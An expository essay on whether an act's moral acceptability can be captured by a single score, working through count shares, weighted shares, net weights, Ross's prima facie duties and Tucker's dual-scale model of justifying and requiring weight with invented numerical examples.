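# Scoring the moral acceptability of actions with a single number, and what the number loses when norms conflict

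## Considerations, verdicts and numbers

A moral score is a single number for how morally acceptable an act is or how well an agent has behaved. Most acts have both merits and drawbacks. A lie can spare someone's feelings, and keeping a promise can leave a third person worse off. Several philosophers, and recently some designers of tests for artificial agents, have tried to combine these merits and drawbacks into one number. It may be the share of relevant facts that favour the act, the act's closeness to the best option, a degree of rightness between 0 and 1, or the extent to which an agent complies with a weighted list of norms. The subject belongs to ethics but also draws on measurement theory, because the arithmetic that a number allows depends on what it measures.

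Consider a doctor whose patient has an infection that the patient's partner could catch. The patient wants to keep it secret, and the doctor is thinking of warning the partner. Three facts bear on the warning, and each has a weight, a number for how strongly it counts:

| Fact about warning the partner | Direction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| It protects the partner | for | 6 |
| It breaks a confidence | against | 3 |
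| It weakens other patients' trust | against | 1 |

The weights are invented for illustration, so someone who thinks a broken confidence deserves a 5 has not made an arithmetic error.

### What counts, and what it adds up to

Each row of the table holds a consideration, or moral reason, which is a fact that counts morally for or against an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses these terms for facts that matter directly, not for facts that matter only by changing the force of something else. For example, threats used to extract a promise may not be a reason to do anything, but they can stop the promise from being a reason. Similarly, suppose the partner in the doctor's case already knows about the infection. The warning would then protect no one, so this fact cancels the first row instead of adding a new objection in a fourth row.

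No single row settles what the doctor should do. Knoks and Slavkovik's *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, which explains this part of philosophy to people who build artificial agents, distinguishes overall moral categories from contributory ones. Overall categories, such as "required", "permissible" and "wrong", reflect all the morally relevant features of a situation and give the final assessment. An overall judgement of an act is a verdict. Contributory categories, such as "a reason for" and "a reason against", feed into the final assessment without delivering it. In their example, a person has promised to meet a friend for dinner but could instead save a drowning child. The verdict is that the person must save the child. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why the person owes the friend an apology afterwards.

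Knoks and Slavkovik add that the two levels call for different explanations. One can explain why it is right, overall, to give money to Doctors Without Borders by pointing to the fact that people are dying. Explaining why that fact is a reason at all requires a moral theory, which might appeal to bad consequences or to human dignity. A score built from considerations can help only with the first explanation, at most, because the considerations, and usually their weights, are inputs to the score. Two people with incompatible moral theories could therefore accept the same inputs and compute the same score. Sharing a formula doesn't guarantee that they will agree about anything if their inputs differ.

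### Duties that can give way

Considerations often come from norms, which are general standards that call for or rule out certain kinds of acts, such as "keep your patients' confidences" or "protect people from serious harm". A norm conflict occurs when no available act satisfies every moral norm that applies. The doctor faces one if the only choices are to warn the partner or to stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes a better-known case from occupied Paris, where a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or to join the Free French in England. It also describes a medical researcher who sees that treating an ill person would take resources from research that later patients depend on.

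If every norm were exceptionless, cases like these would leave an agent with no permissible act. The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic solution in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He argued against two views that he thought were simpler than the facts. Kant, as Ross read him, held that duties such as promise-keeping never yield to duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible, so every apparent conflict is settled by which act produces more. Ross proposed that an act can have the feature of being a *prima facie* duty. An act has this feature because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. His provisional list has duties of fidelity (which covers promises, explicit or implied), reparation, gratitude, justice,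 beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others.

Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty". "Prima facie" suggests a first impression that may prove mistaken, but he meant an objective fact about the act, which remains even when a stronger duty prevails. He wrote that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress should still feel compunction and should make it up to the promisee somehow (later philosophers speak of moral residue). A prima facie duty is also not, strictly speaking, a kind of duty. Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, proposes that to have a prima facie duty to do something is just to have a moral reason to do it, and points out that moral reasons share the features Ross described, including differences of strength. Ross never used the term "moral reason". The chapter *What Are Prima Facie Duties?* argues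 that he also lacked the modern concept of a reason, but agrees that restating his views in terms of it improves them.

The doctor's table reflects Ross's view of promises. His utilitarian opponents held that breaking a promise is wrong largely because it makes people trust one another less, which harms everyone. Ross replied that the breach counts on its own account. He imagined two men dying together with nobody else present, one of whom has made the other a promise, and asked whether the duty to keep it would vanish merely because breaking it could not affect anyone else's trust. Someone who agrees with Ross will list the broken confidence and the loss of trust as separate considerations, each with its own weight, while someone who agrees with his opponents may think this counts one harm twice.

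Ross also gave a rule that connects considerations with verdicts. An act is right if, among all the acts open to the agent, it has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. This seems to call for a calculation. As Olsen spells it out, the agent adds the strengths of the duties to perform the act, subtracts the strengths of the duties not to, and compares the result with that of every alternative. Some of Ross's sentences suggest a different rule, on which the agent should follow the strongest single duty. Olsen gives a case where the two rules disagree. One act fulfils a duty of strength 5, and the only alternative fulfils a duty of strength 4 and another of strength 3. The first act fulfils the strongest single duty, but the second has the higher total, 7 to 5, and Olsen thinks the total is plainly the more plausible guide.

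Yet Ross would have been reluctant to score acts. He saw no general rules for how stringent the various duties are, except that the duties to keep promises, make reparation and return services are quite stringent, and that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to help. He compared judging an act to judging a poem, which is beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody deduces an opinion of the whole poem from its separate beauties and defects. He did use numbers to clarify a point. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, Ross thought that the promise should be kept, and that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it. So even when the amounts of good are known, they don't determine how much the promise weighs. Ross left that to the considered judgement of the person in the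 situation, which he called highly fallible.

### Good comes in degrees, permissible does not

Considerations can be given weights, because one reason can count for more than another. Verdicts are harder to express as numbers. In *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, Berker (2022) sorts moral vocabulary into families, including the deontic and the evaluative. Deontic terms, such as "required", "permitted" and "forbidden", concern what an agent must or may do. Evaluative terms, such as "good", "bad" and "better", concern value. Goodness comes in degrees, so something can be somewhat good, very good, better than something else, or the best. Deontic terms have none of these forms. One act is never "more required" than another, and no option is the "most permitted".

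Neutral lies between good and bad, but nothing lies between required and forbidden in the same way. If either of two antidotes would save a life, giving one rather than the other is merely permitted, which is a separate status and not a halfway point. Berker applies this to a much-cited psychological study in which Cushman, Young and Hauser asked people to rate acts from 1 for "forbidden", through 4 for "permissible", to 7 for "obligatory". Berker asks what a 3 would mean, since on the usual view an act cannot be "a little bit forbidden".

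Some philosophers reject the usual view that an action is either right or not, and hold that rightness comes in degrees. Those who accept the usual view can still use a score, but they need a rule for turning the score into a verdict. They have to specify, for example, whether a score of 0.6 is enough for an action to be permissible, or whether it must be higher than the score of every other option.

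A gradable term does not guarantee a number either. Berker notes that one thing can have more of a property than another without the property coming in degrees. If one act could be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first, no set of numbers could represent that order. Numbers would also fail if, in a great many pairs of acts, neither act were better and the two were not equally good.

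### What kind of number a weight is

Where numbers do apply, they can carry more or less information. The usual classification goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens in the 1940s, and *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives* (Faroldi and Soria Ruiz, 2017) describes the three types of scale that matter here. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like survey answers from 1 for "very boring" to 5 for "very exciting", and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. On an interval scale the distances are also meaningful, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the standard examples, and one converts between them by multiplying and then adding a constant. On a ratio scale, such as weight or height, zero means none of the quantity, and only the unit is arbitrary. A share of a total makes sense only on a ratio scale. If one day is 20 degrees Celsius and another is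 10, the warmer day has two thirds of the total, but in Fahrenheit the same days are 68 and 50 degrees, and the warmer one has about 58 per cent. Two sacks weighing 20 and 10 kilograms, by contrast, have the same shares of their total weight in pounds as in kilograms.

Velleman and Wilkinson report in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that statisticians have disputed the typology since it appeared, but the point about shares depends only on the difference between a conventional zero and a real one. Anyone who turns the weights 6, 3 and 1 into shares therefore assumes that a weight of zero means no moral bearing at all, and that protecting the partner counts exactly twice as much as keeping the confidence.

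Faroldi and Soria Ruiz doubt that moral terms always fit a ratio scale. It may be cruel to make a man run in the heat, and cruel to make him run in the rain, but making him run in both is not necessarily twice as cruel, since the rain might make the heat bearable. On their definition, a ratio scale requires the value of a combination to be the sum of the values of its parts, so the example excludes one for "cruel". This definition is stricter than Stevens's. His table, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, counts density as a ratio scale, even though the density of two stones tied together is not the sum of their densities. The example is therefore better evidence against adding moral considerations up than against their having a zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing reasons assigns 100 units to saving a child and 25 to keeping a promise, while noting that it is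 controversial whether such weights have precise values.

### What the score belongs to

The doctor's table describes only the warning, not silence or anything else the doctor might try. That is enough for some purposes, such as recording the considerations on either side, but it is a poor basis for a verdict. Berker holds that an act's deontic status depends on the alternatives in a way that its goodness does not. (Knoks and Slavkovik reproduce his contrasts in a table but reverse this one.) If the doctor could persuade the patient to tell the partner that same evening, the warning might be wrong, though its own merits and drawbacks would be unchanged.

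A case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, retold in the encyclopedia entry on weighing reasons, shows how far this dependence can go. A person who has promised to meet a friend at a café sees a child in a burning building on the way, and could save the child only by suffering severe burns. If the only choices were to save the child or stand by, standing by would seem permissible. But the person can also keep the promise, and once that option is available, standing by is wrong. The trivial promise rules out standing by, even though the child's need for rescue did not. According to the entry, this is because the weight of the reason to stand by varies with the alternative. It might be 500 against the rescue, because standing by avoids the burns, but 0 against going to the café, which avoids them equally well. If that is correct, some considerations have no single weight to enter in a table until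 the alternative is specified.

A single score can also cover an agent's choices over time. Knoks and Slavkovik describe how this works in reinforcement learning, a training method in which an artificial agent tries out acts and receives a positive or negative numerical reward after each. Training aims to find the policy (a rule that selects an act in every situation) that earns the most reward over time. An act that earns a negative reward can still belong to the best policy because of what it leads to. People similarly judge a doctor's broken confidence differently when it is the only one in a career than when it is one of many. Whoever scores the whole career must decide how much a good decision in one year can make up for a bad one in another, which isn't necessary in the doctor's table because it covers a single afternoon.

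## The share of considerations in favour of an act

One way to turn the doctor's table into a score is to count its rows. An act's count share is the number of considerations for it divided by the total number for and against it. Only one of the three considerations favours warning the partner, so the warning's count share is 1/3. In this score, the loss of other patients' trust counts as much as the protection of the partner, although their weights are 1 and 6. The weighted share is the total weight for the act divided by the total weight for and against it, which is 6/10, or 0.6, for the warning.

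Two more scores use the same totals. If F is the total weight for an act and A is the total weight against it, then:

- weighted share = F / (F + A), which is 0.6 for the doctor
- ratio of for to against = F / A, which is 1.5
- net weight = F − A, which is 2

The ratio and the weighted share carry the same information. A ratio of r corresponds to a share of r / (1 + r), so the doctor's ratio of 1.5 becomes a share of 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6, and both scores rank acts in the same order. The share is easier to handle because it runs from 0 to 1, whereas the ratio has no upper limit and is undefined when nothing counts against the act. Calculating the net weight from the share also requires the total weight in the table. The net weight is total × (2 × share − 1), which for the doctor is 10 × 0.2, or 2. The share is above 0.5 exactly when the ratio is above 1, which is also when the net weight is positive.

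The count share equals the weighted share when every consideration weighs the same. In the doctor's case, the count share is below one half and the weighted share is above it, because the one consideration in favour of the warning has a weight of 6, while the two against it have an average weight of 2. A count will mislead in cases like this, where one serious reason faces several smaller ones.

If the doctor has only two options and every fact that favours one counts equally against the other, their weighted shares add up to 1. Silence then has a share of 0.4, and the option above 0.5 has more weight in its favour. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing reasons discusses whether a reason against one option is always a reason for each of its alternatives. If it isn't, or if there are more than two options, several options might score above 0.5, or none might, so the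 0.5 line no longer identifies the best option.

### How many considerations are there?

The doctor's first row, "protects the partner", could easily have been two rows, since the warning might spare the partner a painful illness now and infertility later. Two of four considerations would then favour the warning, and its count share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Someone who sides with Ross's utilitarian opponents could also merge the two rows against the warning, which would raise the share to 2/3. The facts of the case are the same in all three counts. The share changes because moral facts don't come divided into units that can be counted, which is known as the individuation problem.

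Splitting a consideration leaves the weighted share unchanged as long as its weight is split too. If avoiding the illness weighs 4 and avoiding infertility weighs 2, the share is still 0.6. If the doctor instead weighs each new row afresh and arrives at 5 and 4, the share becomes 9 out of 13, or 0.69. Weights therefore solve the problem only if whoever assigns them checks that the new weights add up to the original one.

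Some rules for counting would at least remove duplicates. The encyclopedia entry describes a person who has two reasons not to shoot Vic, that it would cause him pain and that it would cause him severe pain. These overlap, so adding their weights would count some of the pain twice. Olsen also distinguishes between fundamental and derivative prima facie duties in Ross's theory. Suppose there is a duty to keep a promise only because keeping it would fulfil the duty to maximise the good. The promise duty is then derivative, and Olsen thinks that Ross's totals should leave it out.

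Neither rule determines how finely to divide the remaining considerations. Illness and infertility don't overlap the way pain and severe pain do, but they may still be one fundamental consideration if both matter only because they would reduce the partner's wellbeing. Yet if the patient could infect four people, it is unclear whether their wellbeing is one consideration or four.

Two cases from the encyclopedia entry show that a count has problems with either answer. Killing one innocent person to save two strangers is presumably wrong, while killing one to save a billion people is presumably permissible. If the lives saved make up a single consideration, both killings have the same count share, 1/2. If each life saved is a separate consideration, killing one to save two has a count share of 2/3, well above 1/2 even though the act is presumably wrong. A weighted share can match both judgements.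 If each life saved weighs 1 and the innocent person's right to life weighs 1,000 (these numbers are invented too), the first killing scores about 0.002 and the second almost exactly 1.

Counting kinds of duty instead of facts would give a definite number, since each of the seven duties on Ross's list could count at most once. However, the list is provisional, and the count would be the same whether two lives or a billion were at stake.

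In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter of *The Right and the Good* that contains his rule about the greatest balance, Ross observes that any act has countless effects on countless people and can be correctly described in indefinitely many ways. Both observations make the problem worse. A man who posts a book back to a friend, as he promised, has also given some Post Office officials a few moments' employment. In Ross's view, returning the book is right because the friend gets what he was promised, and the officials are irrelevant to that. He didn't conclude that there are infinitely many duties. Olsen quotes a footnote in which Ross says that many of an act's effects make no difference to whether it is right, although many others always do.

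Still, a complete list of the effects that do matter would be very long, and most of them would be trivial. Suppose the doctor's warning has 100 tiny further effects, half of them good and half bad. Its count share is now 51 out of 103, or almost 1/2, and the partner's infection hardly affects it. If each tiny effect weighs 0.001, the weighted share stays close to 0.6.

### What the weights have to measure

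The table shows what happens to the doctor's four scores when someone changes the list or the weights.

| Change | Count share | Weighted share | Ratio | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (6 for; 3 and 1 against) | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Split the 6 into 4 and 2 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Add 5 to every weight | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.79 | −3 |
| Multiply every weight by 100 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 200 |

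Adding 5 to every weight preserves the order of the three considerations and the distances between them, but it lowers the warning's weighted share to below one half. The weighted share, like any share, therefore needs a scale with a true zero. The net weight also needs one in this case, because there are two considerations against the warning and only one for it, so the change adds 10 to the side against and 5 to the side for. As the added constant grows, the differences between the weights matter less, and the weighted share approaches the count share of 1/3.

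A hospital committee could easily make this mistake. Suppose it rates each consideration from 1 ("doesn't matter at all") to 7 ("matters enormously") and gives the doctor's three considerations 7, 4 and 2. Putting these ratings straight into the formula gives 7 out of 13, or 0.54. But a consideration that doesn't matter gets a 1 on this scale, so the committee should first subtract 1 from each rating, which restores the weights 6, 3 and 1 and the share of 0.6. Even then, the committee has to assume that each further point on its scale adds the same amount of moral importance.

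Multiplying every weight by 100 does not change the share, which is partly an advantage. Two doctors who agree on how the considerations compare will get the same share even if one scores them out of 10 and the other out of 1,000. Their net weights will differ, and a rule such as "act if the net weight is at least 5" means nothing until they agree on a unit.

However, the share does not measure how much is at stake. Suppose the infection is a mild cold, the secret is only slightly embarrassing, and all three weights are a hundredth of what they were. The net weight falls from 2 to 0.02, but the share is still 0.6. A doctor with time to think carefully about only one of the two cases should choose the serious infection, but can't use the shares to decide this because they are the same.

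### When a lesser good gets the higher score

Because the share does not reflect the size of the stakes, it can rank acts in the opposite order from the net weight. Suppose a town can afford only one of two measures. Closing a polluting factory would protect people's lungs but eliminate jobs, and has a weight of 10 for and 5 against. Planting trees along the main road would remove a few parking spaces, and has a weight of 2 for and 0.5 against. Planting trees has the higher share (0.8, compared with 0.67), although closing the factory has the higher net weight (5, compared with 1.5).

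| Measure | For | Against | Weighted share | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the factory | 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Plant trees | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Compared with planting trees, closing the factory has an extra 8 in its favour and an extra 4.5 against it, a net gain of 3.5. But the share in favour for this extra part is only 0.64, below the trees' 0.8, so closing the factory has a lower overall share. Additional good lowers the share whenever it comes with proportionally more harm than was already there. If the town has to choose once and wants the most good left after subtracting the harm, ranking the options by share is a mistake.

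The share does better if the town can repeat an act and has to limit the total harm. Ten rounds of tree planting, with the same weights each time, would total 20 in favour and 5 against. They would do as much harm as closing the factory but leave a net weight of 15 instead of 5. Choosing the act with the highest share makes sense then, but a person deciding whether to break a confidence or save a life can seldom repeat the act.

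The share gives its oddest results for trivial acts, which can score higher than saving a life. Telling a stranger the time might have a weight of 0.01 in its favour and nothing against it, which gives it the maximum share of 1. Breaking a promise to save the child from the burning building scores only 0.8, using the encyclopedia's illustrative weights of 100 and 25. Ross would probably deny that any act scores exactly 1, because he thought that even a right act is likely to have some adverse effect, perhaps a very trivial one, on an innocent person. But the trivial act can still score higher than the rescue. If stopping to answer the stranger makes someone else wait for a moment, and this weighs 0.001, telling the time scores 0.91.

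A weighted share is therefore best understood as a measure of how one-sided the case for an act is, which can help predict, for instance, whether a decision will be controversial. It doesn't measure how much reason there is to perform the act.

### Balances and shares in earlier writers

No philosopher appears to have defended in print the unweighted share of considerations in favour of an act as a measure of its moral acceptability. The better-known precedents weigh the considerations for and against an act, and most yield only a balance between the two sides.

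Benjamin Franklin described the most famous method in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice about a decision. Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into columns for pros and cons and fill them in over three or four days as motives occurred to him. He then estimated their weights and struck out groups that seemed to balance, such as one pro and one con, or one pro and two cons. Once he could see where the balance lay, he waited another day or two in case he had missed anything important, then decided. He called this "moral or prudential algebra", though he admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebraic quantities.

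Franklin's method shows whether the net weight is positive or negative without requiring a number for any single reason. It assumes that reasons on the same side add up, since otherwise two cons could not equal one pro.

Cancelling equal weights would also ruin a share. Suppose the doctor finds another consideration in favour of the warning, with a weight of 3. The totals are now 9 for and 4 against, which gives a share of 0.69 and a net weight of 5. Franklin would strike out the new consideration together with the broken confidence, which also weighs 3. That leaves 6 for and 1 against, so the net weight is still 5, but the share rises to 0.86. If he could cancel the remaining 1 against part of the 6, the share would reach 1. Any act with more for it than against it has a share of 1 once the cancelling is complete.

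Ross's rule also calls for a balance, which Olsen reads as a net weight. In a second passage that Olsen also quotes, Ross describes the right act as the one whose prima facie rightness "most outweighs" its prima facie wrongness. Taken alone, this phrase could also mean a ratio, since 10 outweighs 1 by a factor of ten and 100 outweighs 25 by only a factor of four.

On the ratio reading, however, a person who could either save the child or tell a stranger the time might be obliged to tell the time. One could avoid this by counting the child's need for rescue as a consideration against telling the time, but the result would then depend on how much of each alternative is counted against the other. Subtraction gives the sensible answer whether or not the child's need is counted this way, so Olsen's interpretation is more charitable.

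The philosopher Ted Lockhart comes closest to a count, in a remark in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). He suggests that a theory of prima facie duties may readily treat an act that accords with more of these duties than another as having greater moral rightness, other things being equal. He doesn't turn the count into a share by dividing by the number of duties on both sides. He also limits the claim to cases where other things are equal, which excludes most of the cases in which a count goes wrong, such as three weak duties against one strong one. His own definition of degrees of rightness compares acts two at a time and doesn't count duties.

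The Slovak philosopher Gluchman (2017), in *G. E. Moore and theory of moral/right action*, comes closer to a weighted share. His "ethics of social consequences" judges acts mainly by their results, but unlike Moore he doesn't require a right act to have the best possible ones. What matters is the "prevalence" of positive over negative consequences. If it is very large, the act is "moral", and if it is smaller, the act is merely "right". When negative consequences prevail, the act is "wrong", or "immoral" if they prevail by a great deal. (His first definition of "immoral" has positive and negative the wrong way round, but he gets it right later.)

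Gluchman gives no formula, and "prevalence" could mean a difference or a proportion. His wording suggests a proportion. He speaks of a "maximum" prevalence, and a difference has no maximum, since there could always be more good. But "maximum" might only mean the most the agent could have achieved in the circumstances. He also describes the worst kind of act as one with negative consequences and few or no positive ones, which matches a share close to 0. He doesn't say how large a prevalence makes an act moral and not just right, so we can't tell which the doctor's act, at 0.6, would be.

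The prevalence alone also does not determine the label. An act with only slightly more bad consequences than good ones can still be immoral if the agent intended something much worse and outside circumstances prevented it. An act that turns out very badly despite good intentions is wrong but not immoral.

Gluchman's account makes an act obligatory if its probable good consequences prevail over its probable bad ones by any margin. Taken literally, this would oblige the town both to close the factory and to plant the trees, even though it can afford only one. Scoring each act separately can't prevent this, whether the score is a share or a net weight.

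He also reports an objection from Josef Kuře, who doubts that one can always separate positive from negative consequences when a decision affects several social groups, countries or cultures. The factory's closure might be good for the town and bad for a neighbouring one that loses its main employer. Whoever fills in the table must decide whether to enter this economic effect once, on the side that seems larger, or on both sides. If the effect on one town has a weight of 4 in favour of closure and the effect on the other has a weight of 3 against it, a single entry of 1 in favour gives the same net weight as two separate entries. However, the weighted share of that effect alone is 1 with a single entry and 0.57 with two.

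## How considerations are weighted and combined

Every score described so far gives each consideration a single weight for or against an act, and the heavier side decides, as on a balance scale. Tucker (2020), in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, calls this model Single Scale. Its usual rule is that an act is permissible if the reasons for it are at least as weighty as the reasons against it, and required if they are weightier. If the doctor's only options are to warn the partner or to stay silent, weights of 6 for warning and 4 against make the warning required. The doctor is free to choose only if the two sides weigh the same.

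### What a single scale assumes

On a balance scale, one pan can't go down without the other going up, so whatever pushes the warning towards being permissible must push silence just as hard towards being wrong. Tucker, building on work by Joshua Gert, separates these two effects. A reason's justifying weight is how strongly it pushes an act towards being permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it pushes the alternative towards being impermissible. The fact that a cookie would make you happy helps to justify eating it, but hardly makes it wrong to leave it on the plate. If stopping the car is the only way to avoid killing a child in the street, that fact makes it wrong to drive on. Under the usual rule, every reason has as much requiring weight as justifying weight.

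One can relax this a little and keep the single scale. Tucker describes a rule on which an act is permissible unless the reasons against it are more than twice as heavy as the reasons for it. This lowers the pass mark for the weighted share from 1/2 to 1/3, and amounts to saying that every reason justifies twice as much as it requires. Another rule sets a pass mark for the net weight by permitting an act as long as the reasons against it are less than 5 units heavier than the reasons for it, perhaps because people's freedom to run their own lives always counts for something.

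Under either rule, all ordinary reasons have the same ratio of justifying to requiring weight, but a common view of heroism depends on that ratio varying. In Tucker's example, Liv can jump on a grenade to save five other soldiers. She would have to save them if doing so required no sacrifice, so their lives have requiring weight. Her own life justifies not jumping, but it doesn't make jumping wrong.

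### Two scales

Tucker's own model, Dual Scale, makes two comparisons:

- An act is permissible if the justifying weight for it is at least as great as the requiring weight against it.
- Refraining from the act is impermissible if the requiring weight for the act is greater than the justifying weight against it.

An act that meets both conditions is required.

Suppose someone could donate a kidney to a stranger. In this invented example, the reasons for donating have a justifying weight of 100 and a requiring weight of 5, and the reasons against have a justifying weight of 40 and a requiring weight of 10. Donating is permissible because its justifying weight (100) is at least as great as the requiring weight against it (10), and keeping the kidney is permissible by the same test (40 against 5). The person may do either, even though no two of these weights are equal.

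No single share can express this. Donating has 100 of the 140 units of justifying weight, a share of 0.71, but only 5 of the 15 units of requiring weight, a share of 0.33. Neither share is enough to determine whether an act is required. Suppose a passer-by could throw a rope to a drowning swimmer, and the weights are the same except that the requiring weight for throwing it is 60. The justifying share is still 0.71, but throwing the rope is required, because 60 is more than the justifying weight of 40 for not throwing it. If the potential donor's reasons for refusing had a justifying weight of only 3, the requiring share would still be 0.33, but donating would be required, because 5 is more than 3.

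The model needs two numbers for each act, which Tucker calls the net justifying weight (justifying weight for the act minus requiring weight against it) and the net requiring weight (requiring weight for the act minus justifying weight against it). An act is permissible if its net justifying weight is zero or more, and refraining from the act is wrong if the act's net requiring weight is above zero. Each pair of weights in the table lists the justifying weight first. The weights for the grenade and the wall are Tucker's.

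| Act | For | Against | Net justifying | Net requiring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate a kidney | 100, 5 | 40, 10 | 90 | −35 | optional |
| Throw a rope | 100, 60 | 40, 10 | 90 | 20 | required |
| Jump on a grenade | 500, 500 | 1,000, 0 | 500 | −500 | optional |
| Punch a brick wall | 0, 100 | 50, 50 | −50 | 50 | wrong either way |

The last row represents Tucker's example of a man whose deepest aim is to punch every brick wall he finds as hard as he can. The aim is too stupid to justify anything, but Tucker supposes that it can still commit the man to acting on it. The harm from punching both justifies and requires not punching. Both options are then impermissible, which makes the case a dilemma. One may doubt that a stupid aim commits anybody to anything, but the row shows which weights a dilemma would need.

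If every reason justifies exactly as much as it requires, both net weights always equal the ordinary net weight, so a single scale with one number is enough. An act is then required when that number is positive, wrong when it is negative, and optional only when it is zero, and dilemmas can't occur.

The two weights can also express the view that we must make someone's life good enough but needn't make it better still. Suppose 100 units of wellbeing are enough. The first 100 units then both justify and require an act that provides them, while further units only justify it. Providing 95 units when one could provide 100 is wrong, because the justifying weight of 95 is less than the requiring weight of 100. Providing 100 when one could provide 105 is permissible, because the requiring weight of the better option stops at 100. Tucker contrasts this with a rule that permits any act with at least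 100 units of weight in its favour. He calls that rule incoherent because it would permit an act even if a requiring weight of 1,000 opposed it.

### Doubts about the second weight

Shelly Kagan wrote in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that he couldn't understand how a reason could justify an act without also requiring it. A reason supports an act, and he didn't see how anyone could be justified in neglecting genuine support. Tucker replies that Kagan was thinking in terms of a single scale, on which support for one option automatically counts against the other. This reply is only partly convincing. The table shows that the view's verdicts are consistent, but Kagan could accept the arithmetic and still ask why a fact that really favours an act should leave us free to ignore it.

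The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports another objection, from Sergio Tenenbaum, that such reasons would let people switch between options in an arbitrary way. The potential donor could agree on Monday, withdraw on Tuesday and agree again on Wednesday, and each choice would be permissible. The main argument on the other side is that no other known account explains why people may sometimes favour themselves, or those they love, when doing so is worse. (Some philosophers prefer to explain moral freedom by imprecise comparisons between reasons, which the next section takes up.)

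Even someone who accepts both weights has to decide how much of each to give a reason, and that choice affects which excuses are good enough. The kidney example makes donating optional by giving the stranger's need a requiring weight of only 5. Refusing would then be permissible even if the donor's only reason were a television programme with a justifying weight of 6. The encyclopedia entry weighs reasons differently in its example of a person who must suffer severe burns to save a child. The child's life has 100 units of each weight, and avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5. Both options are again permissible, but only a serious cost can excuse not saving the child. Someone who thinks that a television programme is no excuse for refusing a kidney should choose weights of this kind.

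The two weights also don't establish which of two permissible acts is better. Daniel Muñoz proposes that the better act is the one with more requiring weight in its favour. This works for the burning building, where the rescue has 100 and standing by has 5. In the invented kidney case, however, it makes keeping the kidney better than donating it, by 10 to 5, which most people would find perverse. Other philosophers, now including Tucker, add a third weight for how strongly a reason commends an act, so describing an ordinary act of generosity takes three numbers per reason instead of one.

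### Do the weights add up?

These calculations all took the total weight on each side as given. A real score has to build those totals from individual considerations, and the obvious way is to add them. Kagan criticized adding in an earlier article, *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in one factor, such as whether the agent kills someone or lets them die. If the difference matters there, they conclude that it matters everywhere. According to Kagan, this reasoning assumes that each factor contributes separately and that an act's moral status is the sum of these contributions. But factors might combine differently, for example by multiplication.

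Killing an innocent person seems much worse than failing to save one, but killing a murderous attacker in self-defence may be no worse than failing to warn him about a pit in his path. If killing always added 50 units against an act, the difference would be 50 in both cases. If self-defence instead multiplies those 50 units by zero, the difference disappears in the second case, and we couldn't conclude from that case that killing is generally no worse than letting someone die.

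Jonathan Dancy's objection in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) goes further. He says that a scale treats reasons like butter, where a kilogram weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan. He holds instead that a feature can be a strong reason in one situation and a weak reason, no reason, or an opposing reason in another, a view called holism. Someone's enjoyment is normally a reason to help them do what they enjoy, but not if they enjoy humiliating people. A person's need for help counts for more when nobody else is around, and for less when the trouble is their own fault.

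In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) accepts holism but denies that it threatens the scale. Even physical weight depends on circumstances, since people weigh slightly less when the Moon is overhead. He gives each consideration a default weight, which it has apart from any situation, and an embedded weight, which it has once the situation is taken into account. Some facts switch a weight on or off, as coercion may do to a promise, and others increase or reduce it. Only embedded weights go on the scale. This approach can also include Kagan's multiplication, because one can multiply each weight by a factor that depends on the situation before adding up the results.

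The distinction affects how many rows a table of considerations should have. Suppose a man can save either his wife or two strangers. If his marriage is a separate reason to save her, it gets its own row. If it makes her life count for more, there is one row with a larger weight. Tucker argues for the larger weight because a separate row suggests an absurd train of thought, in which the man would save the strangers if he stood to lose only his wife, but not if he would also lose his marriage. Adding the separate row changes the count share even if the weighted share stays the same.

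Benefits that count for less when there are more of them are a harder case. Helping Bert alone or Ernie alone has a weight of 10, but helping both has a weight of 18. Tucker proposes that each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9, which gives a total of 18. Dalia Drai had already objected that anyone allowed to adjust weights like this could explain away every counterexample. Tucker answers that an adjustment has to hold across a wide range of cases, so a bad one will eventually have implausible results. He compares the method to how scientists infer what electrons are doing from what they can observe. We usually know more about which acts are permissible than about weights, so we infer the weights from those verdicts.

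This is a reasonable defence of addition, but it means that the difficult moral thinking goes into adjusting the weights to the situation, and adding them merely combines the results. Someone who chose a requiring weight of 5 because donating a kidney seemed optional can't then cite the calculation as evidence that it is optional. The weights are informative only if they are derived from one set of cases and produce the right verdicts in others.

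### Overlapping reasons and incompatible ends

Addition also needs a correction when reasons overlap. For example, the fact that shooting Vic would cause pain overlaps with the fact that it would cause severe pain. Adding the weights of the top 60 per cent and the bottom 60 per cent of a phone counts the middle 20 per cent twice, so the weight of the whole phone is 60 + 60 − 20, or 100 per cent. Tucker applies the same correction to reasons. He adds only basic reasons, much as Olsen restricts Ross's totals to fundamental duties, and subtracts any weight counted twice.

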